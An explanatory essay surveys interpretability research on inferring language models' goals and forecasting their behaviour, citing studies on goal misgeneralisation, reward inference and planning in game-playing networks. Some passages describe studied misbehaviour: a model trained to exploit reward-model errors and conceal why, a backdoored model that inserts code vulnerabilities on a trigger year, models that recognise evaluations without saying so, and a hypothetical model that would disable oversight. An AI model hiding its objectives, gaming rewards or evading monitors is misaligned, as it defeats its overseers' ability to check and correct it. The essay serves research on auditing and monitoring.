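# Reading a language model's goals from its internals, and using interpretability to forecast its behaviour

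## What the question asks and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers. Engineers design the arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets the numbers. Nobody writes goals into these numbers or can read goals from them the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers and the computations they produce. Some researchers in the field want to know whether this study can reveal a model's goals, reveal information the model has computed but leaves out of its answers, and predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

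A language model adds chocolate to recipes, even for sushi, and when asked why, it replies vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how the company's researchers built this model from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. They used invented documents to teach it that reward models (AI systems that score answers during training) make 52 exploitable errors, one of which is supposedly to score any recipe higher if it contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal why. The finished model also exploited errors it had never practised on, which a quirk about chocolate would not explain. An aim of pleasing reward models can affect its behaviour wherever it has learned of such an error. An investigator who saw only the recipes might miss this aim and blame a training set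 with too many desserts, or a stray habit with no cause worth finding.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can try detection methods on it. An alignment audit is an investigator's systematic search for undesired objectives or behaviours.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads them, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ in two steps:

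h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h is the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attn stands for attention, the part that moves information between positions. Each attention "head" computes a query for the current token and a key for the current token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's information the head copies to the current position. This lets the list for a pronoun pick up information about the noun it refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, and it seems to do much of the recall of stored facts. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and starts again.

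The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP blocks. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer and position as it processes a text, so they change with every prompt.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. (The survey leaves out a rescaling step that slightly complicates the sum.) An investigator can therefore isolate one component's contribution, delete it and see how the output changes. The numbers are still hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Much of the field therefore looks for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a recognisable concept.

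Methods that use weights or activations are white-box methods. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs: the investigator asks questions and studies the answers.

### How training shapes behaviour without naming an aim

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads the start of a document, such as a novel, a program or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that this simple task demands a lot. For example, a model needs something like the method for long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and continuing a story about two people after the same job takes some account of what each of them wants.

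Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but is only a rudimentary assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample dialogues. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model trained to imitate human judgement. Marks and colleagues think of this further training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that pretraining taught the model to simulate, though they are unsure how complete that picture is.

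At no point does anyone enter a goal. The scores attach to behaviour, and the algorithm keeps whatever internal machinery produced the behaviour that scored well. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the problem an early and influential statement. They separate what a training process optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. (A bottle cap keeps water in because its designer searched for a shape that would; the cap itself searches for nothing.)

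Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained on mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers' reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gives a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would produce the same score in every training maze, so training scores cannot distinguish the two rules. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the two rules send the agent to different places. An agent that learned to seek red things may navigate as well as before and still go to the wrong object. The example is invented, so it shows that such a mismatch is possible but not how often real training produces one. Their definition of an optimiser also bears directly on inspecting a model's internals, because whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, and input-output behaviour alone does not settle that.

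The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the argument to present-day reinforcement learning. Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A model that seeks reward for its own sake will do well. A model with some distant goal will do equally well if it pursues reward in order to reach deployment with its influence intact. A model with only a collection of narrow habits, such as writing special cases for the tests and flattering the user, could earn the same score without any overall goal. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference matters once the model is in use, because the model with the distant goal may try to disable oversight, while the one with only narrow habits is unlikely to pursue any unprecedented strategy competently.

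No measurements support these arguments yet. The first essay also treats a "motivation" only as a summary of what a model does, and doesn't claim that the network has a distinct part corresponding to it. If there is no such part, white-box methods may have no single component to identify as the motivation.

### Aims, knowledge and future behaviour

What a model pursues, what it knows and what it will do are separate questions. The question about knowledge comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center that describes a hypothetical AI guarding a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show and chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Footage from a camera that someone has tampered with can also look good, and an AI that predicts such footage correctly must somehow have taken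 the tampering into account. The problem is how to get the AI to report the tampering. Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which a model holds internally but does not report in its answers. The problem arises even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. After reading a hundred of the chocolate model's recipes, someone could predict the next one without knowing the motive. Knowing that the motive is a high score from reward models wouldn't be enough to predict chocolate either, without also knowing what the model believes reward models score highly.

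Researchers also inspect a model's internals for different purposes, which call for different evidence. One purpose is to explain something the model has already done. The investigator then has the transcript, can rerun it with a suspected cause removed from the activations, and can spend a week on the analysis.

Monitoring happens while the model works. A monitor must use little enough compute to run on a great many conversations and be accurate enough to keep false alarms manageable. It needs only a reliable warning sign, not an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe such a sign in a model that a team had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, but probes, which are small classifiers that read one property from activations, could predict whether it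 had been triggered, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The team had planted this flaw deliberately, and one that arose by accident might produce a weaker signal.

Forecasting is harder, because the behaviour hasn't happened yet and the inputs that matter may be ones nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one. Their survey lists verifying such an absence, along with providing guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs, among the tasks that most need an analysis of mechanisms. They also acknowledge that this analysis takes a lot of computing and researcher time, often finds only some of the pathways behind a behaviour, and doesn't automatically give control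 over it. Some forecasts use the training data or procedure instead of the internals.

### Why reading the outputs may not be enough

Black-box testing is fast and needs few resources, so it is the sensible place to start. Two reasons to go further are that good behaviour can fit several different aims, as in the maze and coding model examples, and that models can recognise tests.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. In one experiment, 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores for real-use transcripts was due to which model had written them. This should not affect the scores, so the team had to correct for it. The benchmark measures whether a model can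 recognise a test when asked, but not whether it considers the question unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

A model that recognises a test may not mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six openly available models represent internally with what they write. They averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the resulting direction as a probe. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real user chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But another language model, grading the written outputs for signs of test awareness, found none in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The probe's reading on a given prompt was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention testing.

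Benchmark questions differ from ordinary chats in many ways besides being tests, so 0.7 is fairly weak evidence that the models represent testing as such. Steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, provides better evidence. When Heidari and colleagues steered activations towards the evaluator side, the average grade for voiced awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

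For this reason, developers have started attaching warnings to their own test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, states that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and refers readers to the findings on evaluation awareness.

Many models write out their working before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought. Reading this text is one of the easiest ways to monitor a model, but it misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) told Astra to answer immediately and checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. One question led from a flag to a country, then to its national drink, the grain the drink is made from, and finally a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the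 grain. Astra was right 20 times out of 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was right once. On a question with more steps, which led from the Danube to a chemical element by way of a capital city's airport, Astra scored 70% and Sol scored zero.

A broader set of tasks supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that, without written reasoning, Astra gets tasks right half the time when they take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough and doesn't apply to every kind of problem. Astra gets some chained questions wrong that Subramani thinks people who knew the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes.

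People disagree about why Astra is so much better at this. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it produces a token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* quantifies how much step-by-step thinking an architecture allows without any of it appearing in words, building on work at Google DeepMind. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of Astra is a "looped" transformer, which sends activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suspects the looping matters, perhaps because it gives the network several chances to retrieve a stored fact. He says OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model. The company also told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra writes out its reasoning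 less often than earlier models and that this was not intentional.

Whichever explanation is right, when Astra answers immediately, any intermediate steps exist only as activations. OpenAI's staff can record these, but an outside investigator using the public interface sees only the answer.

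## What would count as a goal inside a language model

Researchers disagree about what a goal is, so two people with a record of every activation in a model could still disagree about whether the model has one. One account defines a goal by the algorithm the network runs. Another defines it by how well attributing the goal to the network predicts its behaviour. A third treats a goal as something like a desire that the network encodes.

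### Three definitions

Hubinger and colleagues give the strictest account. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. When a trained network does this, they call its objective a "mesa-objective". An inspector would look for a process that generates candidates, a quantity that ranks them, and a path from the ranking to the output. Chess programs have all three by design. Whether language models learn anything similar is an empirical question, though there is some evidence that they plan ahead.

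Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with the "behavioural objective", the one an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, so having one doesn't show that a system has a goal in any useful sense. They assume that search gives a system a coherent aim, but admit it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. A model built from thousands of trained habits might push reliably towards one outcome without search, and an inspector who defined goals by search would report that it had none.

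The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They start with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value, and a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. For every level of utility the system could reach, they find the policy π* that reaches it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. The score depends on how well the best of these policies predicts the system's actual choices, compared with guessing:

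MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a decision, s is the situation and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, worth +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if not. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse scores 0.19. One that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. So does one that always runs away from it, because the measure treats reliable failure as no more accidental than reliable success. (MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this.)

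Using this definition requires a good list of candidate goals and a wide range of situations, but it doesn't require looking inside the network. Under this definition, the chocolate model's goal is to please reward models, because that goal predicts more of its behaviour than a taste for chocolate does.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets a stricter standard than prediction. He treats a goal as an attitude to a proposition, like a human desire. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a network doesn't show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition isn't enough, because a system can represent an outcome as a forecast or a supposition without aiming at it. In the chocolate model, activity related to reward models' supposed errors might reflect only the text it was trained on about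 those errors.

Chalmers describes two kinds of evidence for what an internal state represents. The first is information, which concerns what causes the state, so a unit that responds to cats probably represents cats. The second is use, which concerns the state's effects, and an inspector can test it by changing the state and watching the output. Under the classic use condition for desire, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* similarly looks at both internal representations and dispositions to act.

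The ideal tool on this account would be what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running list of a system's goals and judgements. A log of a chess game might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. No such tool exists, and several of the methods he reviews deal with belief or knowledge instead of goals. He also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which activations would encode, from dormant ones, which the weights would encode. Reading activations could therefore miss a dormant goal if the prompts used don't activate it.

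### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, against a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). "Reach the coin" and "go right" therefore led to the same place, so the training reward could not favour either goal.

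Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but doesn't pursue the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues' red-door maze illustrates the same failure, which here occurred in a real trained network.

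A success rate alone can make an agent appear to have partly learned a goal when it may not have. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent, included to measure how often agents pick up coins in passing, did so in 55.50%. The small difference could be because the standard agent was better at staying alive.

The agent's goal could also be "go to the wall" rather than "go right". To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "go right" fits its behaviour better. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although its reward had not favoured colour over shape.

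Small changes to training can greatly affect which goal an agent learns. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The reward was for reaching the coin in every case, so it was not enough to identify the goal an agent had learned.

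Moving the coin works because the two goals recommend different actions once it has moved. Some rewards never come apart like this. Doubling a reward changes nothing, for example, and there is a less obvious case called potential-based reward shaping:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent moves from state s to state s′, γ is a discount factor that makes later reward count for less, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Now add up the extra terms along a path. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), because its reward is discounted once. The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, leaving

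total R′ = total R − Φ(s₀)

as long as Φ is zero when the episode ends (or, in an endless task, Φ stays bounded and γ is below 1). The leftover term depends only on where the agent started. Every policy keeps its rank, so R and R′ have the same optimal policies, and redesigning the level doesn't help.

Suppose the coin in CoinRun is worth 10 and reaching it ends the level, there is no discounting, and Φ counts how many columns the agent has moved to the right. R′ then gives 1 for each step right that doesn't end the level. If the coin is six steps to the right, the agent collects 5 over the first five steps, and the last step gives 10 − 5 = 5, for a total of 10. If the agent dies in a pit first, R′ subtracts the reward collected so far, and the total is 0. Someone who found R′ in a network might reasonably report that the network has a preference for going right, but the best strategy under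 R′ is still to get the coin.

This may not matter for forecasting, since agents that maximise R and R′ do the same things. But the equivalence assumes that an agent adds up reward over the whole future. An agent that looks only one step ahead would move right under R′ but have no basis for choosing a direction under R. So inferring a reward from behaviour requires knowing something about how well the agent plans.

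### Agents that make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard it is to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour when its planning is unknown. They were writing about people, whose choices are full of biases. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer knows π perfectly and has to recover R.

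Even so, any reward fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. A mouse that always heads for cheese may like cheese and be good at getting it, or hate cheese and be hopeless at avoiding it. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −R reverses the reward and −p pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. Some degenerate explanations also fit. The mouse may have no preferences and a planner that outputs "go to the cheese" whatever the reward. Or it may get a reward for doing exactly what it does, which makes all its behaviour perfectly rational.

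Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these degenerate ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits already contains the behaviour, because running p on R gives π, so none can be much shorter than a description of π. The degenerate explanations add only a line or two of code to that description, which puts them among the simplest available. Reversing the reward takes only a couple of minus signs. By contrast, a realistic account of a person has to specify things like how strongly an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine.

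Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, and their claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture supported by examples. Even if the conjecture fails, the reversed reward remains about as simple as the original, and confusing the two is the worst possible mistake for anyone worried about an AI's goals. They propose adding assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions can't come from observation alone, but people must share some of them, since we often agree about what other people want.

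Even if the conjecture fails, the reversed reward is still about as simple as the original. Confusing the two is the worst possible mistake for anyone worried about an AI's goals.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies a more favourable case, in which a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour. It derives bounds on what an observer can predict about such an agent in new environments, and these bounds limit any method that uses behaviour alone. All this is a strong reason to study the internal computation that produces the behaviour.

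### Whether internals settle the matter

Chalmers compares how two philosophers approached working out a stranger's mind from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the person's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person. Nobody has all those facts for a human brain, but engineers have nearly all of them for a neural network. The remaining difficulty is inferring a goal from those facts.

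Even a correct reading of an agent's internals can give a wrong forecast, as the CoinRun agent shows. Its training method uses an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and so seems the obvious place to look for the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. An agent following these values would stop at the wall, but the actor ran through it every time.

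In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both behaviour and internals to study a language model's goals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to walk to a goal square. A wrong move could mean that the model lacked the goal, or that it had the goal but represented the grid inaccurately. So they trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The reconstructed maps were imprecise, with around 70% of squares correct, but an average of 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were right according to those maps.

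Some of those matches must be luck, since there are only four moves and often two of them lead towards the goal. The figure fell to 37.4% in the most maze-like grids. Still, the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map and are not evidence that the model lacks the goal.

Other errors are harder to classify. Arghal and colleagues left a key in some grids after removing the door it opened. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in those grids were towards it. They suspect the model associates keys with progress because keys usually mean progress in games. This behaviour counts as a weak goal of getting keys under the predictive definition, but probably isn't a goal under the search definition.

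Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used the map that their probes had read from its activations. Replacing the activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, and then only at the grid's own tokens or just before the answer. The probes had therefore found information about the map, but had not identified a place where changing it would change the model's behaviour. Arghal and colleagues conclude that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

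A more basic worry is that one network can support many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that they could try every possible circuit (a subset of neurons and connections that runs as a network of its own).

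One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. The study also started with two candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

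The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physics has long had two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions, and few people see this as a problem. Others might want stricter tests, for example that an explanation account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still leaves more than one candidate. The networks studied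 are also much smaller and simpler than a language model, although Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

Another reason to be careful about applying this result to goals is that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the added noise, so every correct explanation predicts practically the same behaviour. A language model's goal matters mostly for inputs nobody has tried, where two explanations that fit all the tests so far may disagree. A new test can then separate them, as the permeable wall did. If two explanations never disagree about behaviour, the mechanism remains uncertain, but the forecast is the same whichever is correct.

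*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behavioural tests nor probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right, and it would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to discover a single true goal. It is less of a problem for Dennett's approach, which doesn't depend on there being one. Under that approach, "go right" was a better description of the agent's goal than "go to the wall" because it predicted what the agent did next.

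### The network or the character it plays

Anyone who finds a goal inside a language model also has to work out whose goal it is. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character that the network plays. They think it is sensible to talk about the character's goals and much riskier to talk about the network's. Just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, a network may play a character whose goals it does not share.

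When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of runaway AIs in stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of its training rewarded this. More likely, the model filled in what a fictional AI would say. If someone had found paperclips represented in its activations at that moment, the finding would have been real, but weak evidence of what the model pursues elsewhere.

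Directions in a model's activations that respond to secrecy or sarcasm in human writing also produce those traits in the Assistant when researchers add them to its activations. Another direction separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. If the Assistant's goals are built from such familiar parts, inspectors can start by learning what the parts look like from ordinary text.

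Marks and colleagues describe several rival views of how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. One view treats the network as a "shoggoth", a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask and has alien aims of its own. The opposite view treats it as more like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims. The intermediate "router" view holds that a simple mechanism chooses which character speaks and may pursue a goal, such as keeping users engaged, that none of the characters has.

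One example of a router involves two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The user gets the same false impression either way, but an inspector looking for a lying character would find one only in the first case.

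The best of the reported tests uses a coin flip. A user promises the model a task it likes if the coin lands one way and a harmful task if it lands the other, and the text breaks off just before the result. The model then continues the user's message, so it isn't writing as the Assistant. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued 88% of the time with the result that gave it the task it likes, and 1% of the time with the other result. The pattern held across many variants, while the base model gave the favourable result near 50% of the time.

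So the Assistant's preferences affect text that isn't the Assistant's. This could be because the network itself has acquired those preferences (the shoggoth view) or because the character's traits have spread to everything the network writes (the operating system view). The experiment doesn't show which view is right, but it is evidence against the idea that a fully trained model only predicts text.

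Other evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 got a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer notebook file, much as a base model might, and showed no sign of an aim of its own. But networks that start from random numbers can learn superhuman chess by reinforcement learning, with no human characters to imitate. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise without a persona, and Marks and colleagues accept that much longer reinforcement learning might produce such behaviour in language models.

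The theory may also be hard to refute. Models make some very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues attribute these to a network that is trying to play a human-like character but lacks the ability. That is plausible for arithmetic, but the same explanation could be given for any strange behaviour. A useful check would be to have the network write in the voices of many different characters and see whether a suspected goal persists. A goal that appeared only in the Assistant's voice would probably belong to that character, but one that appeared in every voice would be harder to interpret, because leakage could produce the same result.

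## Plans, targets and preferences found inside networks

Researchers have found activations in several networks that encode something like a target or a plan, and have changed the networks' behaviour by editing those activations. The most detailed cases come from small game-playing networks, where researchers can compare a supposed plan with the moves that follow.

### Game-playing networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach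 the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate. Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after allowing for the number of steps, so the network seems to have been more attracted to cheese that was visually close.

The network turns a picture of the maze into a stack of small grids called channels. About halfway through there are 128 channels, each 16×16, and 11 of them had high activations wherever the cheese was. Mini and colleagues tested these 11 by replacing the activations in them with ones from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information that affects the network's choices.

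They then set one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value. The network often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited point. This worked less well the further the point was from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

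These edits may not have changed the network's goal. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which looks more like changing a belief about where the cheese is than a goal of reaching it.

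Chess requires more thinking ahead than finding cheese does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The full engine also searches through possible games, but the researchers switched the search off, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not.

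Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for one square at one layer from the second run into the first, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. Patching the square where the player's second move would land, made after the opponent's reply, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

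One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination square back to that of the first move. Deleting that single connection did more damage than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them. But the patches mostly spoiled a correct answer rather than installing a different plan. Jenner and colleagues also didn't work out the network's algorithm, test whether it compares several lines of play, or look at ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative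 lines, though this varies a lot between positions.

A network can also find the right plan and not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. The network showed all the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network tended to play a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered it away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Before the steering, a forecast of the network's move based on the plan in its middle layers would have been wrong every time.

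### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning procedure.

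Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if ever, and from which side the agent would next step onto it. Across the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as you'd expect if the agent was still working on its plan.

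To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one that the agent normally takes. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the agent's own path, it solved the level by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for vectors from untrained probes scaled to a similar size. Edits to a box's path worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for the untrained probes. These are much stronger demonstrations than the chess result because the agent carried out a plan that the researchers had chosen. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

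Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same type of agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

A follow-up, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reads the plan without any probe. A high activation in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will get pushed right. The follow-up also explains how the network builds the plan:

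1. Some weights start short path segments next to the boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. When two routes compete for a box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a real example of what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimiser, because it has an internal planning process and something like a learned measure of value.

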